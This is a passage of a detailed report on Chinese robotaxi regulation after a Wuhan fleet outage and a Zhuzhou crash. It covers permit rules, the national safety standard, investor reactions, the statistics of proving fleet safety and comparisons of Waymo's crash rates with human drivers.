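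Xpeng's permit in Guangzhou, announced on 26 October, allows the company to charge passengers, which Momenta's does not. China Economic Review reports that Volkswagen's joint venture in Anhui province announced a permit for Level 3 road tests the same day, but Bloomberg had described the freeze as covering Level 4. By the autumn, cities were again issuing Level 4 permits for both early tests and paid rides, but several of Hello's applications were still pending in mid-November.

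### What applicants must show now

Searches found no national list of new conditions that a company must meet to get a permit after the freeze. The clearest changes are in city rules, and Shanghai's are the most detailed. The city's new measures for testing and demonstration took effect on 30 October 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, they include these requirements for Level 4 cars with nobody on board:

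- **Remote operators.** A company needs one for each car. It can apply to have one person supervise up to three cars.
- **Breakdowns.** A car that fails must enter a minimal risk condition immediately. If it cannot continue, the company must send staff to the scene within 15 minutes of the failure.
- **Control link.** The company needs a remote-control platform with a backup connection.

The ministry's 2023 guidelines require at least one remote operator for every three cars. Shanghai starts companies at a stricter ratio, and a company has to persuade the city before it can assign more cars to each operator.

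The most striking change is the 15-minute limit, down from two hours in Shanghai's consultation draft. Two hours is about as long as some passengers waited in Wuhan, which is an obvious possible reason for the change, though the city has not given one. The new limit is demanding but achievable when a single car breaks down. If 100 broke down at once, a company would need dozens of crews on standby or a way to restart most of the cars remotely.

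The rule limits how long a company may take to send staff but not how long they may take to arrive, so a crew could leave on time and then get stuck in the traffic jam that the stopped cars had caused. It applies only to road testing and demonstration application, the stages before a company may charge fares. Shanghai regulates paid demonstration operation partly through separate rules, which may or may not contain a similar limit.

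Other provisions in the consultation draft closely match the problems in Wuhan. A Level 4 car would have to be able to change lanes while carrying out its minimal risk strategy, and to store data on board if its connection failed. A car with nobody inside would also have to accept emergency instructions from the traffic police. If the final technical annexes keep the lane-changing requirement, a company will have to show that its cars can change lanes in an emergency instead of only stopping in the middle of an expressway.

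Shanghai was due to revise its rules anyway, because the old measures were valid only until 31 October 2026. The outage may have influenced the details, but it did not start the revision.

Smaller cities have introduced similar requirements. Since September, Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, has required remotely supervised cars to have backup systems that can bring them to a minimal risk condition if communication fails. Its remote operators need at least 40 hours of training and 50 hours of practice controlling test vehicles remotely.

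Pingshan relies more on distance driven. A company must generally test a type of car for 15,000 kilometres in the district before trying it with an empty driver's seat, then complete 8,000 kilometres of driverless testing before starting driverless demonstrations. These distances may reveal common driving errors, but they are a poor test for a fleet-wide outage because a car could complete them without the company's servers ever failing.

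### The national safety standard

Chinese authorities approved the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking systems.

The standard's basic requirement is that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver and must not create unreasonable risks for passengers or other road users, as the industry ministry explains in Zhitongcaijing's *The mandatory national standard "Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems"* (2026). Such a driver slows down on a wet road and stops for people on a crossing. If the Hello car failed to do either in Zhuzhou, it would have fallen short of the standard.

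To check compliance, inspectors will review whether the carmaker manages safety properly throughout the vehicle's life and examine its safety file, the documents supporting its case that the system is safe. Independent testing agencies will then confirm the results on a track, on public roads and in simulation. Cheng (2026) adds in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that companies must run all three kinds of test themselves before they deploy a system.

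According to TechNode, the standard also covers remote assistance and sets rules for when and how a car enters a minimal risk condition. But it regulates vehicles and their makers more than the companies that run fleets. If a server fault caused the Wuhan outage, the standard would govern how each car reacted, but not how well the operator maintained its servers.

The standard may also take time to reach many robotaxis, because the ministry describes it as a baseline for product approval, and most pilot cars run on temporary plates under local permits. Cities can close this gap themselves. Shanghai's consultation draft would have made cars meet the technical requirements for product approval from the demonstration application stage, before they carried paying passengers.

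Neither event prompted the standard. The ministry began drafting it in 2025, and Digital Policy Alert records that public consultation closed on 13 April 2026, the day before the ministries' meeting. Such consultations usually last about two months, so the draft was probably public by mid-February. The drafters had more than three months after the outage to strengthen the text and may have done so, but the ministry mentions neither Wuhan nor Zhuzhou in its explanation.

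### Reporting incidents

Shanghai's new measures require a company to suspend the activity concerned after a serious incident, report the incident to the city within 24 hours and submit an analysis within five days. An incident is serious if it involves an injury, a death, an airbag deployment or a major social impact. The Zhuzhou crash would probably qualify because people were hurt, and the Wuhan incident because of its effect on the public. The rules as summarised do not require the city to publish the reports.

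Under a planned national standard, cars and company platforms would send data on safety events to a national supervision platform. The industry ministry consulted on the proposal in March and April 2026 and formally began the project on 30 September, with 18 months to finish it. National regulators could use the data to look for patterns across cities and companies, which is difficult when each city collects its own reports.

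In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court also clarified that judges may order manufacturers, operators and others to provide complete driving records if needed to establish the cause of a crash. This could help victims more directly than reports to regulators, because victims could ask a court to obtain evidence that a company had refused to give them.

Most of these measures were under way before the Wuhan outage, as the table shows.

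| Measure | Earliest known work | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 | Drafting began in 2025 | Approved; takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| Police standard for test cars in traffic | Issued on 28 February 2026 | In force since 1 July 2026; recommended only |
| Mandatory test of compliance with traffic rules | Project began on 27 January 2026 | Draft |
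| National reporting of safety events | Consultation in March and April 2026 | Being drafted |
| Shenzhen's revised testing rules | Draft public before the outage | In force since 1 June 2026 |
| Shanghai's new testing measures | Old measures due to expire in October 2026 | In force since 30 October 2026 |
| Three-level safety evaluation | Announced on 14 April 2026 | No published version found |

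Only the three-level evaluation first appeared after the outage, and it is also the measure with the least to show so far.

### Was Zhuzhou a reason for the freeze?

The available evidence suggests that regulators were responding to Wuhan alone. Bloomberg linked the freeze to the Wuhan outage in April, without mentioning Zhuzhou, and reported in July that the outage had triggered the halt. Caixin, as summarised by China Economic Review, also traces the tightening to the mass failure in March. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) connects the April inspections to Apollo Go's failure in Wuhan.

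CGTN's English report of the April meeting refers to "recent safety events" without naming them, so officials may have had Zhuzhou in mind as well. But Chinese nouns usually do not distinguish singular from plural, so the plural may be the translator's choice. Reuters referred to "a recent incident" in its report of the same meeting.

FT中文网's *China's robotaxi race hits a safety pause* groups the outage, the Zhuzhou crash and the freeze as signs of a shift towards safety. It is an opinion column, and the connection is the columnist's interpretation, not an account of why officials acted.

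The timing also counts against a direct link between the crash and the halt in permits. Regulators kept issuing permits for almost four months after the crash and reportedly stopped within a month of the outage. Zhuzhou may still have made officials quicker to act after the outage, especially if they had read the companies' safety reports, but no official or well-sourced account says so.

Officials have not explained why an outage that injured nobody led to a national freeze when a crash that seriously injured people did not. One likely reason is scale. Hello had a few dozen cars in Zhuzhou, and stopping them removed the immediate danger. The Wuhan outage appears to have been a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many vehicles at once, and it struck the country's largest operator. Such a fault can block more roads as a company adds cars, so a limit on new cars contains the risk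 while officials investigate, although it does not make individual cars better at braking for pedestrians.

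## How did investors respond?

Robotaxi shares fell by a few per cent when news of the permit freeze broke on 29 April 2026. In September a Shanghai state fund led a round that put about $100 million into Hello's robotaxi business. Over the year, some analysts began to look at measures other than fleet size, though most of these were financial.

### The crash and the outage

Hello is a private company, so it has no share price to show how investors reacted to the Zhuzhou crash. The closest substitutes are the share prices of Baidu, which probably supplied the car, and of Pony.ai and WeRide, which would suffer if regulators tightened the rules for everyone. All three are listed in both Hong Kong and New York.

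The crash happened on a Saturday, so investors could first react on Monday 8 December 2025. By Tuesday, Caixin was reporting that the crash had rattled the industry and revived fears of tighter regulation. Searches found no report linking a move in any of the three companies' shares to the crash. Shares in two of them, Pony.ai and WeRide, had already slumped on their first day of trading in Hong Kong a month earlier, according to Caixin's *Pony AI, WeRide Tumble in Hong Kong Debut Amid Robotaxi Doubts* (2025).

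The Wuhan outage began on a Tuesday evening, after the Hong Kong exchange had closed and shortly before New York opened. Searches found no figures for the next day's trading. Malik (2026), in *BIDU Stock In For A Rough Ride*, reported for the investors' network Stocktwits that by 29 April Baidu's shares had risen about 17 per cent from an eight-month low at the end of March. Someone who bought the shares around the time of the outage would therefore probably have made money within four weeks.

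Malik does not say how the wider market moved in those weeks, and the recovery may have come from Baidu's other businesses. The shares might have risen further without the outage, but their price shows no sign of lasting damage.

In principle, investors had more reason to worry about Wuhan than about Zhuzhou. Wang wrote that system-wide failures may be harder than isolated accidents for companies that have yet to earn sustainable returns. After one crash, a company may have to pay compensation and suspend service locally, whereas a fault that stops a fleet can end the company's income across a large city in one evening.

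### The news of 29 April

Bloomberg's report that China had suspended new Level 4 permits came out on a Wednesday, while the Hong Kong market was open. Published figures for the falls in share prices that day range from about 2 to 6 per cent. EVWire's *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage* gave different figures from those in Malik and The Star, which carried the Bloomberg report.

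| Report | Where and when | Baidu | Pony.ai | WeRide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Star | Hong Kong for Baidu, during the day; exchange not stated for the others | Down as much as 3.9% | Down about 2% | Down about 2% |
| Malik | US overnight trading, before the main session | Down 2% | Down 5.7% | Down 2.8% |
| EVWire | Hong Kong for Baidu; exchange not stated for the others | Down 2.8% | Down 5.5% | Down 4.7% |

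The figures differ largely because they measure different things. Bloomberg's 3.9 per cent is Baidu's largest fall up to the time of writing, and EVWire's 2.8 per cent may reflect a later price, after the shares had recovered a little. Malik's article appeared at 2:36 a.m. in New York, when few people trade US shares and a small number of orders can move the price. None of the three reports says that its figures are closing prices.

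The sources also disagree about which company's shares fell most. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that Baidu's shares fell 3.9 per cent and its rivals' fell less. That matches Bloomberg's figures, but in the other two sets of figures Pony.ai and WeRide fell more than Baidu. So it is unclear whether investors mainly punished Baidu, whose cars had stopped, or worried about the whole industry.

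None of these reports includes how the overall Hong Kong or New York market moved that day. Baidu's shares were already heading for a third straight daily loss in New York, so part of their fall was probably unrelated to permits.

In the week to 8 May, the first full week after the news, Pony.ai's US shares fell 6.1 per cent to $9.29, according to Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker. The broker's index of smart-car shares excluding vehicle makers, a rough comparison, fell 1.5 per cent. Pony.ai's shares had already lost around 30 per cent between January and 29 April, and WeRide's almost 10 per cent.

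### What a one-day fall can show

Share prices fall when investors expect smaller profits or a longer wait for them. The wait matters a great deal for robotaxi companies. In early May, investors valued Pony.ai at about 38 times the revenue Soochow forecast for 2026, so they were paying mostly for what it might earn much later.

The share price falls reported on 29 April are what one would expect if investors foresaw a short pause in permits. As an illustration, suppose that all of a company's profits lie far in the future, that investors want a return of 12 per cent a year, and that a permit freeze delays those profits by three months. The company is then worth 1/1.12^0.25 of its earlier value, or about 2.8 per cent less, which is within the reported range. Permits did begin to return within two or three months.

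However, the same 2.8 per cent fall could also occur if investors saw a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would cut the company's value by 28 per cent. The price reflects only the average of such expectations, so it cannot show whether investors had changed their minds about how safe the cars were.

To estimate how news affected a share price, analysts normally subtract the change they would have expected given the market's movement. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market falls by 1 per cent, they would expect the share to fall by 1.2 per cent. If it falls by 2.8 per cent, only the other 1.6 percentage points could come from the news. The reports from 29 April do not contain the figures for this calculation.

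Even then, robotaxi shares move so much that a fall of a few per cent may mean little. WeRide's US shares fell by 7.09, 11.04 and 8.58 per cent on three successive days from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). Together these falls removed about 24 per cent of the company's market value, far more than the news of the freeze had. On the third day, WeRide published third-quarter results that showed record quarterly revenue, but its loss before share-based pay had grown by 22 per cent in a year and its cash had shrunk by about 2.47 billion yuan since December. The first two falls came before the results, which therefore cannot explain the whole decline.

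Baidu has a different problem as a test case, because robotaxis are a small part of its business. One Stocktwits user complained that investors gave Baidu's robotaxis no value in good times and a negative value when something went wrong. Overall sentiment about Baidu on the site stayed "neutral" that day.

The freeze could have helped established companies by keeping newcomers out. According to the machine-written summary of Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026), industry executives saw the restrictions as short-term structural support and asked for targeted safety rules like those in aviation. WeRide earned more than 90 per cent of its robotaxi income outside China in the third quarter. Both factors would have softened the freeze's effect on share prices for reasons unrelated to safety.

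A share price also leaves out most of the harm to people other than shareholders. Injuring a pedestrian or stranding a passenger on an elevated road costs shareholders money only if courts, regulators or customers make the company pay.

### Hello's new money

In mid-September 2026, nine months after the crash, Hello's robotaxi company Zaofu announced that it had raised about $100 million. The investors valued it at close to $3 billion, including the new money. A fund manager owned by Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment led the round, according to Yicai Global's *Hello Robotaxi Arm Raises USD100 Million to Build 10,000-GPU Computing Cluster* (2026). Minhang Financial Investment, apparently an arm of Shanghai's Minhang district, and the venture capital firm China Creation Ventures also invested.

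The published accounts of the round quote no investors, so their reasons are unknown. According to these accounts, Zaofu will spend most of the money on a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors (chips used to train AI models), work on the end-to-end driving model and a supply of good training data. Li Zhichao, the robotaxi business's finance chief, told 赵 that the money would also pay for research staff. Better software might make the cars safer, but neither Yicai Global nor 赵 lists safety as a separate purpose.

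Local industrial policy probably played a part. Li said backing from the lead investor would speed up Hello's business in Shanghai. The city wants Level 4 taxis operating at scale by 2027. A state fund may accept more risk than a private one in return for local jobs and technology. Chen Liteng, the analyst who had criticised Hello's testing, saw the round as evidence that private investors and local state funds still have confidence in robotaxis run by ride-hailing and mobility platforms.

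The valuation makes sense only as a bet on future growth. Hello had built just over 100 of its HR1 cars, so it was valued at nearly $30 million per car. Pony.ai's market value in early May was about $4 billion, or roughly $2.4 million for each of the 1,700 vehicles it had later that month. WeRide had around 1,000 robotaxis in China alone, but its market value in early May was about $2.7 billion, less than Hello's valuation in the September round. These comparisons are crude because the dates differ and both rivals have other businesses.

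Yicai Global also reports that Zaofu still aimed to deploy more than 50,000 robotaxis by 2027. Hello had the same target before the crash, so Yicai Global may have repeated an old figure.

The valuation from this private round needs some caution because the new investors bought only about 3 per cent of the company. Such investors often negotiate protections that ordinary shareholders lack, such as the right to get their money back first, and the terms of this deal are not public. Searches found no valuation from before the crash to compare it with, and the crash may have lowered the price that investors were willing to pay. They may also have examined Hello's safety records in private. Even so, Hello was able to raise a large sum after a serious crash with no published explanation.

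### What analysts and companies say matters

Chen also described the change in investors' priorities most clearly. He told Zhao that the market was moving from judging companies only by how many cars they deploy to judging them by their safety data, operating costs and gross margin on real orders. He expected the industry to pay more attention to safety limits and to complying with each city's rules.

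Two of Chen's three tests concern money, and a company could pass both with cheap cars and plenty of passengers, whatever its crash record. Chen was also describing what he thought other people wanted. The investors in Hello's round did not explain why they invested, so his comment is only an informed opinion about them.

Li's remark that Hello was not aiming for a high number of cities also suggests a change, but Hello could not have expanded quickly anyway because several test permits were still pending.

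Analysts had relied heavily on fleet size before the crash. In November 2025, S&P Global (2025) called Pony.ai's growth outlook robust, citing forecasts of its fleet size. Analysts expected the fleet to grow from 219 robotaxis in 2024 to about 928 by the end of 2025, nearly double in 2026, and perhaps exceed 100,000 by 2030. They also expected the company to lose $202 million in 2025.

A year later, 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) was more demanding. Pony.ai now sells many of its robotaxis to partners, who run them and pay for its technology. Product sales, mainly of these cars, grew by 124.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, against 66 per cent for services. A sale brings in money only once, so according to the article, Pony.ai's prospects depend on whether partners order again and whether licence fees and shares of fares grow. They also depend on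 whether the company can enter new cities more cheaply and employ fewer support staff.

These are better questions than how many cars a company owns, but safety is not among the article's main tests. Employing fewer support staff per car would improve the profit margin but could make the service less safe. The long waits in Wuhan suggest that a company can have too few staff when many cars stop at once.

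On 11 May, 12 days after the news of the freeze, Soochow's analysts wrote that they remained firmly optimistic about Level 4 vehicles in 2026. They named Pony.ai and WeRide among their preferred Hong Kong shares, and the headline of their report presented Hello's application to test in Changsha alongside their favourable view of the industry. They listed trade wars, a weak world economy, slow technical progress, slow adoption of electric cars and geopolitics as risks, but not accidents or the loss of permits.

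Brokers tend to be optimistic and often reuse the same list of risks from week to week, so the omission is weak evidence of what Soochow's analysts privately thought. They were too cautious about revenue, forecasting about 720 million yuan for Pony.ai for all of 2026. The company reported roughly 770 million in the first nine months.

Company leaders continued to talk about scale. In June the ride-hailing company CaoCao announced a plan to deploy 100,000 robotaxis and 100,000 driverless delivery vans by 2030. It had set the robotaxi target before the outage and now added the vans. At the HR1 handover in July, Yang Lei also spoke of a contest of scale and commercial efficiency.

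A commentary reposted on Sina, *萝卜快跑"趴窝"三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (2026), argues that the industry sped up in the three months after the outage. Its main example is Xpeng, which produced its first mass-production robotaxi on 18 May and completed the first ride of its internal trial on 9 July. But Xpeng had announced the project in November 2025, so the example shows that the outage did not stop a project already under way. It is weak evidence of whether companies would start new ones as readily.

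### What the companies put first in their results

Companies put the figures they think investors want to see at the top of their results. The table compares figures from before the outage with the latest ones.

| Company | Before the outage | Latest figures | Safety in the latest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | More than 3 million rides in a quarter, reported in November 2025 | 30 cities by October 2026; about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter | An "excellent" record, without a figure |
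| Pony.ai | About 1,160 robotaxis at the end of 2025 | 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 | Insurance premium per car down 19% |
| WeRide | A similar number to Pony.ai at the end of 2025 | More than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October 2026 | No figure in the highlights |

In November 2025, before the outage, Pony.ai reported that its robotaxi revenue had risen 89.5 per cent in a year, and it planned to have 3,000 robotaxis by 2026, according to Caixin's *Pony AI Plans to Triple Robotaxi Fleet to 3,000 by 2026* (2025).

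A year later, Pony.ai's third-quarter filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), began in much the same way. Robotaxi revenue had risen 165.4 per cent to $17.8 million, and the fleet was on course for 3,500 cars by the end of the year. The next highlights were a larger service area in Guangzhou and expansion abroad, and the fourth and last was safety. After Pony.ai renewed its policy, insuring each of its latest robotaxis cost 19 per cent less than a year earlier. The premium was about 40 per cent of that for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50 per cent in 2025.

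This is at least a number that an insurer with its own money at stake has to accept. But Pony.ai presented it as a saving, under a heading about how its safety record improves the economics of each car. Its chief executive, James Peng, similarly said that long-term investment in safety and research was bringing wider market access, larger operations and lower costs. The company's main targets for 2026 all concern growth: 3,500 cars, 20 cities and three and a half times the previous year's robotaxi revenue.

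The company is growing faster than before the freeze. It had 1,975 robotaxis on 30 June, according to AutoTechInsight (2026), so it added almost 800 in the third quarter, about as many as in the first half of the year. The return of permits that quarter may explain only part of the increase, because factories were also producing more cars and some of the new ones went abroad.

WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) put revenue and gross margin first. The company also reported that each of its robotaxis in China completed an average of 21 rides a day, and that its Guangzhou service now made money on each car before counting company-wide costs. These figures on use and profitability are more informative than a fleet count, but they do not show how often the cars crash or get stuck.

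Baidu changed the figures it emphasised. In November 2025 it gave investors its total number of rides. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of its latest results, gives no quarterly total. It reports that fully driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170 per cent from the previous quarter, but does not give the starting level, and that Apollo Go doubled its fleet in Dubai. Baidu may have had less reason to stress total rides after closing most of its Wuhan service, though it has not said so.

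The number of cities Apollo Go counts kept rising, from 27 in June to 30 in October, though it seems to include places where the service is only testing, such as London. Apollo Go had driven more than 390 million kilometres in total by the end of October. According to 杨, Baidu followed that figure with a claim of an excellent safety record, but 杨's account includes no crash or injury figures.

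## Which figures could show that a robotaxi fleet is safe?

A fleet's crash rate is its number of crashes divided by the distance it drove. Baidu gives investors the distance but not the number of crashes. Growth figures are even less useful, because ride and vehicle counts only roughly indicate how far a fleet drives, and the number of cities doesn't indicate it at all. If a company doubles its fleet, and each car drives as far and injures people as often per kilometre as before, twice as many people will be hurt even though its growth figures have improved.

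The distance a fleet has driven becomes useful evidence of safety once the company also discloses what happened on those drives. Simple statistics show how far a fleet has to drive before a clean record is good evidence that it is safe.

### What a clean record can prove

If serious injuries happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per kilometre, the probability of driving a kilometre without a serious injury is 1 − *r*, and the probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For small *r*, the second probability is very close to *e*^(−*rn*), where *e* is about 2.718.

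That probability falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. So if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* kilometres would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

Hello's robotaxis had driven about 70,000 kilometres without an accident by August 2025. By the rule of three, that record rules out only accident rates above about one per 23,000 kilometres. At that rate, someone driving 15,000 kilometres a year would have an accident about every year and a half.

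The same record provides almost no evidence about serious injuries, which are much rarer. A fleet that seriously injured someone every 10 million kilometres on average would have a 99 per cent chance of driving 70,000 kilometres without doing so, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would have a 93 per cent chance.

A company needs to drive about 30 million kilometres without a serious injury to show that its serious-injury rate is below one per 10 million kilometres. If one serious injury occurs, it needs about 47 million. At 10,000 kilometres per car a month, the pace of Hello's test drivers, 25 cars would take ten years to cover 30 million kilometres and 1,000 cars would take three months. A large fleet therefore produces safety evidence faster, but it also exposes many more people to the cars before there is enough evidence to judge their safety.

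Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made an early version of this argument for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they killed people no more often than American drivers did. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting cars into service.

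### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays constant, but companies keep changing their software. An update can make the cars safer or introduce a new fault, so kilometres driven on an old version are only partial evidence about the new one. If a company with 1,000 cars updated them every month and counted only the distance since the last update, it would never count more than 10 million kilometres. Even with no serious injuries over that distance, it could show only that its rate was below one per 3.3 million kilometres.

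The kilometres also have to be driven in conditions similar to those the fleet is meant to handle. A clean record on dry, quiet suburban roads would not show that a car can stop for someone on a wet crossing in central Zhuzhou.

Robotaxi figures are also hard to compare with those for human drivers, which usually come from the police. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites research showing that more than half of American crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies in the United States had to report almost any contact, including one case in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Dividing each set of reports by the distance driven would therefore make robotaxis look much more dangerous than they are.

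### How Waymo compares with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison that searches found. It covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from federal reports, with human crash rates calculated from police records and traffic estimates. The human rates are matched to Waymo's operating areas, road types and vehicle types.

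Waymo's cars were in 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85 per cent reduction for suspected serious injuries. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, with 96 per cent fewer injury crashes (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). Kusano and colleagues found none of 11 crash types in which Waymo did significantly worse.

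Waymo did this analysis itself, so a newer study by outsiders is a valuable check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police.

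Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which drove about 50 million miles (80 million kilometres). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent rarer. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 3 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. A good result in one city may therefore not hold in another.

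The evidence is weaker for the kind of crash that happened in Zhuzhou. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, which is compatible with a pedestrian crash rate anywhere from 97 per cent lower than human drivers' to 69 per cent higher. Two of the 64 happened on wet roads. Waymo has since reported 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026. This evidence is stronger because it covers more than five times the distance, though it comes from the company.

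The absence of deaths in the IIHS data is also weak evidence of safety. Human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads, so they would be expected to have only about one in the 50 million miles Waymo drove. For zero deaths over that distance, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

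Some of Waymo's advantage has little to do with how well the cars drive. Almost half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect for driverless cars from several American companies. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the share rose to 44 per cent, which removes about 42 per cent of the gap with human drivers. Waymo's crashes also tended to happen on slower streets, with nearly half where the limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

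Even with these reservations, the two studies show that Waymo's cars very likely crash less often than human drivers in the places studied. Teoh and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other companies, and it cannot replace data on Hello or Apollo Go. They had to leave Waymo's American rivals out of the comparison because only Waymo published enough mileage data.

### Why distance misses an outage

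Even a very low crash rate would not have predicted what happened in Wuhan. Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. If the cars fail independently, the chance that all 100 stop in the same hour is (1/10,000)^100, or 10^−400, which is effectively zero. But if all the cars depend on one server with the same hourly chance of failing, the whole fleet will stop about once every 14 months.

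Each car stops equally often in both cases, so the average distance between stops is also the same. With independent faults, the company has to recover one car about every four days, whereas with the shared fault it has none to recover for months and then 100 in one evening.

Adding cars gives more evidence about faults in individual cars, such as brake failures, because every kilometre each car drives is a separate test. It does not solve this problem, because the evidence about a shared server depends on how long the server has run, however many cars use it. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 years without a fleet-wide outage to show that such outages happen less than once in ten years. No company can wait that long, and none keeps the same servers for 30 years.

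Companies need other evidence. They could, for example, cut the connection to a group of test cars and publish how many reached a safe place without help. Such a test would cover only the faults its designers had thought of, but companies would learn within a day what they might not learn from decades of mileage data.

Injury figures, such as injuries per kilometre, would also not have reflected the Wuhan outage, because nobody was hurt that night.

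### Better measures for an outage

The most direct measure is the number of cars that stop because of one fault, alongside the number running at the time. To count the stopped cars, a company must recognise that separate calls for help have the same cause. An Apollo Go agent said staff could look into a problem only with a vehicle number, and claimed not to know of a wider failure, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

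A second useful figure is the time from when a car stops until someone who can help reaches the passengers. City News Service describes a passenger surnamed Zhou who eventually got through to customer service from an elevated road, but no one had reached her after an hour and a half. Passing traffic police rescued her. If Baidu measured only how quickly it answered calls, its figures would leave out most of her wait, and if it counted any rescue as its own, the police's rescue of Zhou would improve its record.

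Other road users need to know how long each stopped car blocks the road. The same report should include the road's speed limit, because a stopped car is most dangerous on a fast road.

Averages can hide an outage in all of these figures. Suppose a company has 1,000 stopped cars in a year. It clears 900 of them in five minutes each, but the other 100 stop on the same night and take 90 minutes each. The average is 13.5 minutes and the median is five. Regulators and passengers would learn more from the longest waits and from how many cars were stuck at the same time.

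### A trapped hand in Shenzhen

A company or the police can also change a safety record by deciding what to count. In the autumn of 2026, while people were getting into a stationary Pony.ai robotaxi in Shenzhen, one passenger closed the door on another's hand. Traffic police watched the full video and ruled it an accident but not a traffic collision, according to Gasgoo's *Hand Caught in Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Pony.ai blamed passenger error. The injured woman had minor injuries, and online rumours of a severed finger were false.

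This case adds one to a count of people hurt while using a robotaxi but nothing to a count of traffic collisions.

The police ruling is reasonable, since there was no collision and the car was not driving. But the lack of a driver affected what happened next. The woman panicked and thought the driver's door was the problem. Pony.ai restricts outside access to that door to keep passengers away from the controls. She did not try the rear handle, which worked. In an ordinary taxi, the driver could have got out and opened the door for her. A company trying to make driverless taxis safer should record such cases, even if they don't belong in a comparison of driving ability.

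American researchers also have to decide what counts as a collision. Jang's instructions for sorting federal reports do not count cases in which someone opens a door against a stationary robotaxi. The IIHS team excluded 76 incidents that it did not consider crashes, including some in which a car park barrier came down on the car. Towing is normally a sign of serious damage, but companies often tow an automated car simply because it cannot resume driving itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the automated car was usually stationary when the other vehicle hit it.

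Counting only at-fault accidents changes the figures even more. Gasgoo writes that robotaxis in Shenzhen have far fewer "liability accidents" per 10,000 kilometres than taxis and ride-hailing cars, but gives no figures or source. The term presumably covers only accidents for which the robotaxi was responsible. In the IIHS sample, the researchers thought a driverless Waymo was the main contributor to only five of its 64 crashes, and possibly to five more. A count based on fault would leave out at least 54. That may be the right count for deciding who pays, but it would not reveal that a car kept braking abruptly and getting hit from behind. The count also depends on who decides fault, and outsiders cannot check it unless the company or the police publish the cases.

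### What companies have to disclose

China and the United States both require companies to report some incidents, but American rules make much more information available to the public. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) went further when it adopted new rules on automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The table compares these rules with the federal crash-reporting order, in force since 2021, and with what is known of the Chinese rules.

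| | China | California | US federal regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Shanghai requires a report on a serious incident within 24 hours | Required from test cars and commercial services, in the federal format | Required above certain thresholds, if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash |
| Distance driven | No duty to publish found | Required | Not required |
| Cars stuck in a traffic lane | Shanghai's rule applies if the social impact is major | Required | Not required unless there is a crash |
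| Public access | No duty to publish reports found | Researchers have long used the crash reports; access to the new stoppage data is unclear | A public database, with parts of many descriptions blacked out |

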